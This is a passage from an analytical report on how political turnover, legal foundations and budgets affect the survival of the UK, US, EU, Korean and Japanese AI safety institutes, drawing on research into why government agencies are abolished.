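By then the center's staff were also dealing with the request to report informally to a White House office. ABC News quotes critics who fear that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. An informal arrangement can change quickly, so its practical importance is uncertain. If it lasts, the third British explanation, that a government has little to gain by closing an agency it can steer, would apply in Washington too. The control that protects the center from closure could also take away its freedom to publish unwelcome results.

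For this reason, Lewis's ratio of 3.3 probably overstates the center's risk of termination. It is little help in judging the center's risk of being hollowed out, which looks considerably higher. The administration has shown that it wants a body to evaluate AI models and that it wants close control over who runs it.

### Two changes in London

The UK institute was eight months old when Labour won the July 2024 general election and replaced Rishi Sunak's Conservatives, who had founded it. Under Lewis's coding, the new government counted as unfriendly to the institute, but Labour had not fought its creation. Ministers kept it in DSIT and expanded the department by moving the Government Digital Service (GDS) into it. Seven months after the election, Peter Kyle renamed the institute and narrowed its remit.

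The larger upheaval came when one Labour prime minister replaced another. Andy Burnham took office in the summer of 2026 and abolished DSIT in July. Sunak had created the department in 2023 to make Britain a leading power in science and technology. Its work on science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, digital services to the culture department, and AI to the Cabinet Office and a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

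The timing fits the research on parliamentary systems better than it fits the American theory. Labour could have abolished Sunak's department as soon as it won in 2024, but it did the opposite. A new prime minister then broke it up within weeks of taking office, much as the nine-country research would suggest. The motive James and colleagues attribute to ministers, to make their mark, is plausible here too, though the UK government's stated reason in its fact sheet was that technology and innovation were not separate sectors and belonged in every part of economic and social policy.

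In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, calls the change a mistake and points out that it mostly restores the arrangements that existed before 2023. Such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds in new computer systems, adjusted salaries and lost productivity. She argues that DSIT had only just recovered from the disruption of its own creation, and that officials now have to start again. Her article is about government as a whole and does not discuss the institute's prospects, but some of the costs would fall on its staff too.

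The institute now has a more powerful host, the Cabinet Office. The institute sits near the prime minister, and a new AI Taskforce in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet is to drive overall strategy. This closeness makes it easy for a future prime minister to reshape the institute. Governments also move units out of the Cabinet Office as readily as they move them in. The fact sheet that announced the institute's arrival also listed four functions that would leave to "slim down the centre", including the Public Sector Fraud Authority and the Investment Security Unit, which screens foreign investment.

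The institute's role may also overlap with the Taskforce's. For now the division of labour seems clear, since one body sets policy and the other tests models. If a later government thought two AI bodies at the centre were too many, merging them would be the obvious step. Dunlop notes a related weakness, that the new minister for AI has responsibilities in two departments but does not control GDS in either. Because no single minister is responsible for the whole subject, perhaps none has a strong reason to defend this part of it.

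### Seoul, Tokyo and Brussels

South Korea is the closest parallel to the United States. It has a directly elected president, and when its institute opened in November 2024, the opposition Democratic Party controlled the National Assembly. The conservative president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law within weeks, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party won the election that June, which gave his party both the presidency and the assembly.

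By Lewis's coding, the Korean institute is in the same position as the US center, with an unfriendly president, unified government and the same legislative majority as when it was founded. His two ratios would again multiply to 3.3. But Lee's party has shown little sign of ever wanting the institute closed. The assembly it controlled passed a general law on AI almost unanimously in December 2024, and Lee campaigned on large public investment in AI. Thirteen months after he took office, the international network of AI safety institutes met in Seoul.

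The comparison shows that the weakest step in Lewis's method, at least for this subject, is the assumption that a new party is hostile to what the old one built. This is true often enough across hundreds of American agencies to produce a large average effect, but it has to be checked in any single case. Republicans had attacked Biden's AI policy before they took office, whereas the Korean Democrats and British Labour had no comparable objection to the institutes they inherited. A later party might, so the American figure remains a reasonable guide to what could happen if AI safety becomes more partisan in those countries.

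Fumio Kishida's government founded Japan's institute in February 2024. Shigeru Ishiba succeeded him that October, and Sanae Takaichi succeeded Ishiba a year later. All three belong to the Liberal Democratic Party, so Lewis would not count any of their governments as unfriendly. The European findings suggest more caution, because each new prime minister has a chance to redesign ministries, and the party's coalition partner also changed in October 2025. Even so, many ministries share in directing the institute, so a new minister would have to consult many colleagues before reshaping it.

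The European Commission fits the theory least well. Its members come from national governments of different parties, and it has no organised opposition waiting to replace it. Ursula von der Leyen's first Commission created the AI Office, and she remained president when her second took office in December 2024, although the commissioner responsible for digital policy changed. The office's exposure seems to have been low so far because von der Leyen has no predecessor's project to undo. This is an inference, since none of the survival studies covers the Commission.

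### The next changes of government

Carpenter and Lewis's estimates of the riskiest age range from five to twelve years, so the next national elections fall in or near the dangerous period for every institute. The timing is closest for the US center, whose fifth year ends in November 2028, the month of the next presidential election. A Democratic win would again give it a friendly president in Lewis's sense, while a Republican win would extend its current exposure to January 2033. The British and European elections fall within about a year of the end of their institutes' fifth years, and a Korean president elected in 2030 would take over an institute that had just completed its fifth year.

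Scheduled election dates are less informative in parliamentary systems. Burnham became prime minister outside the normal cycle of general elections, and Japan replaced two prime ministers that way. Japan's Liberal Democrats are due to choose a leader in September 2027, which could bring in a new prime minister before the next general election.

The last column of the table scores each institute's exposure to turnover from 0 (well protected) to 3 (exposed). The US center scores 3 because its government is openly critical of it and it has already lost two directors. The UK scores 2 because a new prime minister has shown that the institute's department can be uprooted. Korea also scores 2 because it has had a change of party in the kind of system where the evidence that turnover endangers agencies is strongest, though the change has done no visible harm. Japan and the EU score 1 because neither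 has had a new governing party at the top. These scores are judgements, and lowering Korea's to 1 would be easy to defend.

| Institute | Fifth year | Next scheduled election or change | Leadership since founding | Exposure score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2027 to November 2028 | General election by August 2029 | New party in July 2024, new prime minister in 2026 | 2 |
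| US center | November 2027 to November 2028 | President and Congress, November 2028 | New party in January 2025 | 3 |
| EU AI Office | Early 2028 to early 2029 | European Parliament, June 2029; new Commission, late 2029 | New Commission in December 2024, same president | 1 |
| Korean AI Safety Institute | November 2028 to November 2029 | National Assembly, April 2028; president, spring 2030 | New party in June 2025 | 2 |
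| Japanese AI Safety Institute | February 2028 to February 2029 | Upper house, summer 2028; lower house by early 2030 | New prime ministers in 2024 and 2025, same party | 1 |

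## The founding instrument and legal powers

A hostile government needs the legal power to close an agency, and that power depends mostly on how the agency was created. A president can revoke a predecessor's order by issuing a new one, but repealing a statute normally requires both chambers of Congress to pass another statute and the president to sign it.

Most American agencies lack that protection. *Agencies by Presidential Design* (Howell and Lewis, 2002) reports that presidents and their appointees created a solid majority of the bodies listed in the *United States Government Manual*. The National Security Agency and the Peace Corps began with executive orders. Some agencies get a statute later, as the Peace Corps did within seven months, and Congress is now considering one for the US center.

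### Why a statute protects

According to Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, an opponent who wants to abolish an agency needs only the president's support if the agency rests on executive action. If it rests on a statute, the opponent also needs majorities in both chambers and the support of the authorizing committees, which write the laws for a policy area, and the appropriations committees, which decide how much money each agency gets. An agency without a statute can usually count on allies only among the appropriators.

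Lewis thinks the difficulty of repeal is only part of the explanation. Congress often writes a detailed statute because it does not trust the president to run an agency the way Congress would like. It may give the agency's leaders fixed terms or require that they come from both parties. Such an agency tends to stay close to what members in the middle of Congress want, so Congress has less reason to close it.

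To test this, Lewis looked at fixed terms and party rules separately. Neither makes an agency harder to abolish, so neither should lengthen its life if protected agencies last longer only because they are harder to abolish. By his coefficients, party rules roughly triple an agency's typical life and fixed terms lengthen it by about half, though the result for fixed terms is only weakly significant. Lewis also had no measure of the policies agencies produced, so he had to assume that those of protected agencies were closer to what Congress wanted.

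### How large the effect is

The ratio of 0.48 in Lewis's 2002 study compares agencies founded by statute with those created by executive action. The 95% range is about 0.37 to 0.63, and other versions of his model give ratios between 0.39 and 0.54. Kaufman had found no difference between the two kinds of agency, but he had far fewer closures to study.

Carpenter and Lewis split executive action into three types. Presidents issue executive orders, and department heads issue departmental orders. Reorganization plans were presidential proposals that took effect unless Congress blocked them, under a procedure that lapsed in the 1980s. The table gives Carpenter and Lewis's coefficients and standard errors for each type, relative to agencies created by executive order.

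| Founding instrument | Share of agency-years | Hazard ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | 9% | 1 | |
| Departmental order | 34% | 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.99 |
| Reorganization plan | 8% | 0.43 | 0.23 to 0.80 |
| Statute | 49% | 0.35 | 0.23 to 0.53 |

Agencies created by departmental order survived somewhat better than those created by the president, although a later administration can close either kind without asking Congress. Carpenter and Lewis don't explain the gap, which is barely significant. Perhaps new presidents look first at orders signed by their predecessors. The US center began in a department, so the most relevant comparison is between a statute and a departmental order. For that comparison, dividing 0.35 by 0.68 gives about 0.5, the same halving of risk that Lewis found.

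It is less certain that the statute itself causes the difference, because an agency that can get one from Congress probably has more supporters to begin with. Lewis controlled for an agency's type of work, the year it was created and whether one party controlled the government at the time, and the effect of a statute remained. But he had no measure of outside support, which he says would have been ideal, so some of the halving is probably due to the agency's supporters.

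Both datasets also classify agencies by how they began. An agency created by order still counts as an executive creation if Congress gives it a statute years later, so the ratios do not directly measure the effect of a later statute. Such a statute probably helps, since it creates the same obstacle to repeal, but nobody has estimated by how much.

The estimates also carry over poorly to Britain. Lewis cites Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell, who argued that legal structures bind future governments only weakly in two-party parliamentary systems, because a new majority can change the law. British politicians protect a policy better by spreading its benefits widely and organising the people who gain from it.

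The coalition government's cull of public bodies, which began in 2010, shows that a statute gives a British public body limited protection. Ministers could close non-statutory bodies themselves, but for many of the others they needed new powers, which Parliament gave them in the Public Bodies Act of December 2011, 14 months after they announced the review. The House of Lords also made them drop a long list of further bodies that they might have wanted to change later. The need for legislation led to delay and some concessions, but the government still got most of what it wanted.

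### Regulators last longer

An agency's powers matter as well as its origin. In Lewis's 2004 study, a regulatory agency had about a 48% chance of surviving 50 years, against 25% for other agencies. These estimates control for statutes, fixed terms and the other protections, so more careful design by Congress does not fully explain why regulators last longer. In the version of his model that estimates the risk of termination at a given time, regulators' hazard rate was 0.45 times that of other agencies. Greasley and Hanretty also found a lower rate for regulators in Britain, with a ratio of 0.50, but they compared regulators only with bodies that represent interest groups.

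Fifty years is a long horizon for institutes that are two or three years old, but the same model gives the odds for any age. It has this form:

ln T = 2.26 + 0.49 × statute + 0.94 × regulator + … + 1.39 × ε

Here T is the agency's lifetime in years, each feature is 1 if the agency has it and 0 if not, and ε is random variation with a standard normal distribution. A coefficient of 0.49 multiplies the median lifetime by exp(0.49), or about 1.6, and one of 0.94 multiplies it by about 2.6. For a permanent agency with none of the features in the model, the median lifetime is exp(2.26), or just under ten years.

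| Agency | Median lifetime | Chance of reaching ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No statute, not a regulator | 10 years | 49% |
| Statute, not a regulator | 16 years | 63% |
| Statute and regulator | 40 years | 84% |

Lewis writes that a statute raises the chance of surviving 50 years by 20 to 30 percentage points. This is likely a mistake, because the formula with his main coefficients gives a gap of at most 14 points at any age. The figure may come from another version of the model. His estimate for 15 years, a gain of 10 to 15 points, fits the formula.

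Lewis attributes the regulators' advantage partly to the politics around regulation. One plausible reason is that closing a regulator leaves rules with nobody to enforce them, so a government has to move the work elsewhere or repeal the rules too. Closing a body that tests AI models by voluntary agreement doesn't create this problem.

### The dismantling of statutory agencies in 2025

Lewis's data end in 1997, so they do not cover 2025, when the second Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development (USAID) despite its statutory basis. John F. Kennedy had created the agency by executive order in 1961, and Congress established it in law in 1998. In early 2025 the administration froze foreign aid and put most of the agency's staff on leave. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, announced in March that he had cancelled 83% of its programmes. On 1 July the State Department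 took over what was left, although Congress had not repealed the 1998 law.

The courts did little to stop this. In March Theodore Chuang, a federal judge in Maryland, found that Elon Musk and his Department of Government Efficiency had probably violated the Constitution in dismantling USAID, partly because only Congress had the power to abolish it. An appeals court suspended his order ten days later. In July Carl Nichols, a judge in Washington, dismissed a suit by unions representing USAID employees because he thought they had to take their complaints to federal labour boards first. In September the Supreme Court let the administration withhold about $4 billion in foreign aid that Congress had approved. None of these rulings restored the agency or established that a president may abolish a statutory agency alone.

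The Department of Education, which Congress created in 1979, kept its name but lost about half its staff. A judge in Boston ordered the administration to reinstate nearly 1,400 employees, but the Supreme Court suspended his order in July 2025 while the case went on. This is a clear example of hollowing out, because the statute kept the department legally open without protecting its employees' jobs.

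A better precedent for the US center is the Minority Business Development Agency, another small unit of the Commerce Department. Richard Nixon created its forerunner by executive order in 1969, and Congress established the agency by statute in 2021. In March 2025 Trump ordered officials to cut it and six other bodies to the legal minimum, and the department removed nearly all of the agency's staff. Twenty-one states sued. In May John McConnell, a federal judge in Rhode Island, ordered the administration to reverse the cuts at this agency and two others. In November he ruled for the states on the whole case, reasoning that the cuts had left the agencies unable to carry out the duties, or spend the money, that Congress had assigned them.

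A statute therefore still gives an agency's defenders a basis for a lawsuit, and specific duties help them more than a bare statement that the agency exists. They must also show that the cuts harmed them, which the states could do because they received grants and services. Hardly anyone could show this for a center that tests AI models, since it gives out no grants and developers take part voluntarily. Its employees might have to go to the labour boards, as USAID's did.

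For these reasons, a ratio of 0.5 probably overstates how much a new statute would protect an American agency today. The ratio for formal abolition may still be close to 0.5, because the administration has left most of the statutes in place. Statutes seem to protect agencies much less against hollowing out, which Lewis never measured. Congress can also close an agency without repealing its statute by ending its funding, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment.

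### The US center and the bills in Congress

No statute establishes the US center. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, announced it in November 2023, days after Biden signed his executive order on AI. The center survived Trump's revocation of that order in January 2025 because it rested on the Commerce Department's own authority. The same authority let Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, change it. On its *AI Safety Institute* page, the department describes the 2025 overhaul as Lutnick's plan "to reform the agency", under Trump's direction.

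The center's present tasks come from the department too. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center arranges voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, and compares American systems with those of adversaries. But a 2020 law gives NIST a general duty to work on AI standards and measurement. If a secretary closed the center, NIST would still have that duty, and other staff could take it over.

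Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026) describes the practical effects of the center's lack of legal standing. When the administration put export controls on Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models, the center had apparently tested one of them days earlier. Its director was reportedly briefed on the model's technical capabilities, but the decision resulted from a contest among presidential advisers. Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has to listen to the center. In May the department removed details of the center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation.

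Two bills would give the center a statutory basis. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), the commerce secretary "shall establish" a center inside NIST within 60 days. It would be renamed again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, but by Lewis's definition it would be the same agency because it would stay in NIST. The director would have to evaluate American and foreign models, set up a process for voluntary agreements and help NIST develop standards.

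Some provisions directly address the problems of 2026. The secretary would have three months to appoint a director. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy, and the director could send recommendations straight to the National Security Council. Each year the secretary would have to report the center's budget, goals and staffing gaps to one committee in each chamber. Those reports would give the committees a regular reason to pay attention, which is how Lewis expects a statute to work.

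But the secretary would still choose the director, who would have no fixed term. The director "may" publish evaluations but need not, so a repeat of this year's halt in publishing would be legal. The center would have no power to regulate, make rules or enforce them. It also could not publish information a developer had shared with it without the developer's consent.

The bill's most important weakness is that the whole section expires five years after it becomes law. If a coder counted the center as temporary for that reason, Lewis's ratios would put its risk of termination at about 1.8 times that of a permanent agency without a statute, so the codified center would be more exposed than it is now. That overstates the risk, because Congress often renews expiring laws, and even if it did not, a secretary could probably keep the center going on the department's authority. Still, the center's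 supporters would have to make their case to Congress again in the early 2030s.

Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 18 June 2026 with four co-sponsors, one of them a Democrat. A week later the House Science Committee sent it to the full House by 29 votes to 0. A substitute text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) kept the duty to establish the center. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the committee's disagreements were about how much money to authorise, which members left for later. Several AI companies support writing the center into law.

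The other bill is the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, by the Republican Todd Young and the Democrat Maria Cantwell. It would also require NIST to establish the center, to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices. The bill lists 17 functions, ranging from watermarking AI-generated content to listing occupations that need training. The director of NIST would have to consult a group of companies, universities and civil society organisations every three months. The House version is closer to what the center does now, while the Senate version resembles the broader body of 2023, and the two chambers would have to settle that difference.

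Unanimous committee approval has not led to a law. St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, reported in mid-September that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon. The center still has the name the administration chose rather than the one in either bill. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

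Larger bills could also change the center's position. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, drafted a Great American AI Act that would move the center out of NIST, keep it in the Commerce Department and have it license the auditors who check AI developers. Transformer calls that role "regulator-adjacent". If Lewis's result for regulators applied even partly, the role would help the center more than a statute alone would. But the draft would also override many state AI laws. Most Democrats opposed that, which left the draft almost no chance of passing in this Congress. In July Obernolte proposed a separate FRONTIER Act, which would set national rules on independent audits and incident reports for the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

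### The EU AI Office

The European Commission created its AI Office with a formal decision on 24 January 2024. Under that decision alone, the Commission could end the office with another. But the AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted later that year, gives the office's work a much firmer base.

The act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models. Under Article 88, the Commission "shall entrust" those tasks to the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To take these tasks away from the office, the Commission would have to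 propose an amendment, and both the Parliament and the Council of member states would have to agree.

The law protects the AI Office's task better than the office itself. Article 3 of the AI Act defines the office as a function of the Commission, and any reference to the office in the act legally means the Commission. Article 88 leaves the Commission free to organise itself as it likes. A future Commission could merge the office's units with the staff who enforce its other digital laws, rename the result and argue that it had complied. Lewis would probably count that as a termination only if the location changed too.

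The 84% chance of reaching ten years in the table above is only a rough guide, because none of the American or British figures covers a body of this kind. Still, there is little doubt that the office has better survival prospects than the other four institutes, since it is the only one with both a binding legal task and the powers of a regulator.

### London, Seoul and Tokyo

The UK institute has the weakest legal basis. Sunak announced it, and officials set it up as part of a department, without an act of Parliament. In its founding paper, the government stressed that the institute was not a regulator. Labour took office promising legislation on the most powerful AI models, and in November 2024 Peter Kyle talked of making the institute an arm's-length body with more independence from ministers. In July 2026, Transformer noted that the institute still had no direct regulatory powers. Developers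 give it access to their models by agreement, which is why the White House could interrupt that access in September.

The July reorganisation that moved the institute to the Cabinet Office needed no vote in Parliament. The prime minister could have merged or closed it in the same way. He could also abolish DSIT, a whole department, so the institute's vulnerability is normal for British government. A statute would protect the institute less in Britain than it would in the United States, for the reasons Moe and Caldwell give, but it would at least make a government explain itself to Parliament.

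South Korea's institute has a basis in statute, but the wording is weak. The country's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, more than a year after the institute opened. Under Article 12, the science minister "may operate" an AI safety institute but is not obliged to keep it open. The article lists the institute's work, which includes analysing risks, studying policy, developing evaluation methods and cooperating with other countries. It also allows the government to fund the institute within the limits of the budget.

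A minister could therefore close it without breaking the law, and nobody could sue as the American states did. The article still has some value, because the National Assembly has recognised the institute by name and defined its tasks, and closing the institute would leave an obviously empty provision in a major law. Lewis's data do not distinguish between laws that require an agency and laws that allow one. It seems reasonable to place the Korean institute's survival prospects between those of a statutory agency and those of one created by executive action, but no study has measured that.

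Japan's institute has no statute of its own. The government set it up in February 2024, by agreement among ministries, as a unit of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which is governed by a law on information processing. Japan's AI law of May 2025 created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and did not mention the institute. But it also required a national plan for AI, and the plan the cabinet adopted in December 2025 calls for a stronger institute. The institute has no regulatory powers, and its guidance is voluntary.

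A cabinet plan binds ministers politically until they adopt the next one. Ending the institute would probably take agreement among the ministries that direct it, a real obstacle in practice even though no law requires their agreement. The institute is also unlikely to lose its host agency suddenly, as the British one did, because a Japanese government would need legislation to abolish the agency. The government could still close a unit inside the agency without legislation.

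### Scores for legal basis

An institute scores 0 if a statute imposes duties on it, 1 if a statute only permits it to exist, 2 if it rests on a formal executive act, and 3 if it rests on a minister's decision alone.

| Institute | Legal basis in December 2026 | Regulatory powers | Exposure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Prime minister's announcement, no statute | None | 3 |
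| US center | Commerce secretary's decision, no statute | None | 3 |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision, and duties under the AI Act | Documents, evaluations, withdrawal of models, fines | 0 |
| Korean AI Safety Institute | AI Basic Act, which permits it | None | 1 |
| Japanese AI Safety Institute | Agreement among ministries, and a cabinet plan | None | 2 |

The EU's score could be 1, because the Commission keeps the right to reorganise itself. The US center's could be 2, because Congress has set aside money for it by name but must renew that support every year. If the House bill became law, the center's score would fall to 0, though 1 would be fairer because of the expiry date. Either score would be the largest improvement open to any of the five institutes, but the law would do more to prevent the center's abolition than to restore its lost staff and freedom to publish.

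## Budget

A government that cannot easily repeal an agency's statute may still be able to stop funding the agency. Researchers have found little evidence that agencies with large budgets are less likely to be closed than those with small ones. Who decides on the money, and how often, probably matters more. American and British studies seem to conflict on whether governments close more agencies when they are short of money.

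### The size of the budget

Carpenter and Lewis measured agency size in two ways. The first was whether an agency had its own line in the federal budget, which was true of 64% of agency-years. Agencies with a budget line had 0.88 times the hazard rate of the others, with a 95% range of 0.67 to 1.16, so a budget line may give no protection. The second was an agency's budget at its creation, for the 229 agencies with usable figures. By their coefficient, an agency that started with ten times as much money as another had a hazard rate only about 7% lower, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

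Having a budget line and the size of the first budget are weak tests of an agency's prospects. Many small agencies have a budget line, and a first budget doesn't show whether funding later grew or shrank. A falling budget may be a much worse sign than a small one. Carpenter and Lewis mention two transport regulators, the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Civil Aeronautics Board, that budget cuts had arguably killed before Congress formally closed them.

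Greasley and Hanretty could not find reliable figures for the costs and staff of British public bodies over their whole study period, so they compared types of body instead. Executive bodies, which usually have their own staff and budgets, had about half the termination hazard of advisory committees (hazard ratio 0.54, corrected range 0.42 to 0.70). Executive bodies are more expensive to close, but they also do different work and more often have a statutory basis, so size is only one possible reason for the difference. The comparison does not help to rank the five AI institutes, since all of them have paid staff and a programme of work.

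The size of an institute's budget affects whether it is hollowed out. Testing the most advanced AI models requires computing power and specialists who could earn far more at private companies. If the budget falls, the institute loses the ability to do this work long before anyone closes it.

### Who controls the money

Congress can easily close an agency that depends on annual funding, as it did in 1995 with the Office of Technology Assessment, its adviser on science. The office cost about $22 million a year and had roughly 140 permanent staff. Republicans had won both chambers in 1994 and promised to start their spending cuts with Congress itself. According to Carpenter and Lewis, the leadership presented the closure as a saving, but many Republicans resented the office for moving into subjects outside its original charter, such as health care. Democratic majorities had overlooked this expansion.

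The office had some Republican defenders, among them Amo Houghton of New York. In June 1995 the House voted to fund a smaller version with money from the Library of Congress. The Senate would pay only for an orderly shutdown, and its position prevailed. The office closed at the end of September, when the fiscal year ended.

Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment by ending its funding, and never repealed the 1972 law that created it. An agency that needs new money every year closes if its supporters can't assemble a majority to fund it. Supporters of the office have since tried several times to revive it. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for that purpose, but the Senate did not agree.

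In today's dollars, the office had four to five times the budget of the US center. Closing it saved almost nothing relative to a federal budget of about $1.5 trillion, so the deficit cannot have been the main reason. An agency with a small budget may be an attractive target, because politicians lose little by closing it and can still point to it as a cut.

An agency with its own income is harder to attack in this way. James and colleagues found that British executive agencies had some protection if they depended less on money voted by Parliament. Companies House, for example, funds its work from company registration fees. Closing such an agency would save the Treasury little, and ministers would have to find someone else to collect the fees and provide the service.

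Fee income protects an agency best when its work has to stay in government. Fees did not protect the new public corporations that the British government was preparing to sell.

None of the five AI institutes has income from fees on the companies it tests. Developers submit models to the British, American, Korean and Japanese institutes voluntarily, and a compulsory charge would probably need legislation. The European Commission already charges the largest online platforms a yearly supervision fee under its Digital Services Act, but the AI Act has no similar fee. A fee would also make an institute depend on the companies it tests, though this is a smaller problem if the law fixes the amount than if companies can withdraw their support.

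### Deficits and debt

Carpenter and Lewis predicted fewer agency closures when the government is deep in deficit, because closing an agency costs money at first and may never save any. Politicians nonetheless often justify closures as a way to save money. When Hazel O'Leary defended the Energy Department in 1996, she cited an earlier official study of plans to abolish it, which estimated a saving of only $3.5 million, from eliminating the secretary's own office and staff.

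Carpenter and Lewis measured the federal surplus or deficit each year in billions of 1995 dollars and estimated a coefficient of 0.004 for each billion of surplus. A budget balance that is better by one standard deviation, about $102 billion, therefore multiplies the hazard rate of termination by exp(0.004 × 102), or about 1.5. They calculated that an agency facing constant large deficits would be over 15 percentage points more likely to survive 50 years than one in better fiscal times.

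The result is not robust. Governments with plenty of money also create more agencies, and a new agency may absorb several old ones, as the Drug Enforcement Administration did with four earlier bodies. When Carpenter and Lewis controlled for the number of agencies created each year, the coefficient fell to 0.001 and lost statistical significance. Two other versions of the model gave p-values of 0.07 and 0.11, which are at best weak evidence. Each additional agency created in a year raised the hazard rate of existing ones by about 8%. A generous budget can therefore endanger an agency if the government spends the money on new agencies that could replace it.

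A rise of one percentage point in unemployment increased the hazard rate by about 21%, which Carpenter and Lewis had not expected. Deficits and unemployment usually rise together in a recession, so the two effects would partly offset each other. If unemployment rose by three points and the deficit by $102 billion in 1995 dollars, Carpenter and Lewis's main model would imply a hazard rate about 17% higher.

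Greasley and Hanretty studied government debt, the total a government owes, rather than the yearly deficit. They report that heavy debt increases closures, as they expected, but their estimate varies with an agency's age and the government's politics. The table applies their coefficients to an increase in debt of one standard deviation, about 5% of GDP. A ratio above 1 means more debt raises the risk of closure. "Left-wing" and "right-wing" mean one standard deviation to the left or right of the average government.

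| Age of the body | Average government | Left-wing government | Right-wing government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 5 years | 1.06 | 1.19 | 0.94 |
| 10 years | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

Under an average government, debt raises the risk of closure only for bodies in about their third to seventh years, and by no more than 6%. It lowers the risk for very new and older bodies, as in the American study, so the two studies conflict less than their abstracts suggest. The clearest difference is that debt seems to push left-wing governments towards closures more than right-wing ones. Greasley and Hanretty had expected this, partly because some right-wing parties tolerate debt as a way to limit what their opponents can spend later.

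The British institute, three years old and under a Labour government, is in or near the highest-risk cell of this table. But British debt ranged from 26% to 52.5% of GDP in the data and now exceeds 90%, so the model cannot give a sensible figure for today. The American estimate has the same problem. The largest deficit in Carpenter and Lewis's data was $310 billion in 1995 dollars, while recent deficits of about $1.8 trillion are roughly $850 billion in those dollars. Their model would imply that agencies are now almost impossible to close, yet the Trump administration dismantled USAID while running a deficit of that size.

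The evidence applies even less to the other three institutes. The EU's ordinary budget has to balance, so the Commission does not run a deficit in the American sense, and no comparable study covers Korea or Japan. Public finances may influence a decision in any of these places, but they are not a sound basis for ranking the institutes, so the scores below leave them out.

### The British institute's settlement

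Of the four institutes that only do testing and research, the UK's has by far the largest known budget. DSIT allocated it £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year. DSIT (2025) planned £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, a total of £240 million. This is the same £240 million that Civil Service World's *Spending Review* had already reported as part of the government's settlement for its AI plan.

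DSIT said the £60 million was enough to maintain current operations, but it was 9% less than the year before. At 2% inflation, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26. The institute would have had to shrink slowly or find savings while the models it tests became more capable and more numerous.

In October 2026 HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the institute, equal to half of its four-year plan, in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It did not say how many years the money would cover. If the institute spent it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget would rise to £100 million a year.

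*UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News) converted the £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, the planned £60 million a year is about $80 million, and £100 million would be about $134 million. The institute had more than 100 technical staff by mid-2026, according to DSIT (2026).

The four-year budget could still change. DSIT called its figures a guide and kept the freedom to move money away from work that was not delivering the expected results. Parliament votes the money each year but almost never refuses a government's request, so the Treasury and the minister in charge have the real control. A new spending review could reopen the later years. The department that made the plan no longer exists, though money normally follows staff when the British government moves a unit.

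Even so, the October announcement is good evidence of support. It came three months after the new prime minister had broken up DSIT, when the government could easily have neglected the institute's budget. The same package included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, £70 million for a centre to find cyber vulnerabilities and £60 million for a national cyber defence programme. All three will work on subjects close to the institute's own. If Carpenter and Lewis are right about new agencies, a later government may find it convenient to merge some of them, and the institute could absorb the others or be absorbed by one of them.

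### The American earmark

The US center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). Congress earmarks this sum for the center within NIST's budget. ABC News put it at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which fits the $80 million above. These accounts include no exact staff figure, but if a specialist cost $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

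The center kept its earmark even though the administration's budget request for fiscal 2026 would have cut its host, NIST, by about $325 million. Congress rejected the cut and gave NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, $10 million of it for the center. The center takes about half of 1% of NIST's money, so NIST could absorb a moderate cut without touching it. But under a cut, NIST's leaders would have had to choose between the center and older programmes with more established defenders.

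The center has one advantage over the Office of Technology Assessment, which had no host agency to fund it. If Congress dropped the earmark, NIST could still pay for the center from its general research money. The earmark matters most when the administration is hostile, because it shows how much Congress expects NIST to spend on the center. But the administration succeeded in withholding foreign aid in 2025, which suggests that even an earmark may not make it spend the money.

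Some politicians want the center to have more money. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources". He said the government struggles to recruit people who can test AI models because they earn more in private companies, and he wanted the center to bring in talented people for limited terms. Jay Obernolte, whose bill would establish the center in law and authorise $20 million a year for it, thought it needed closer to $100 million.

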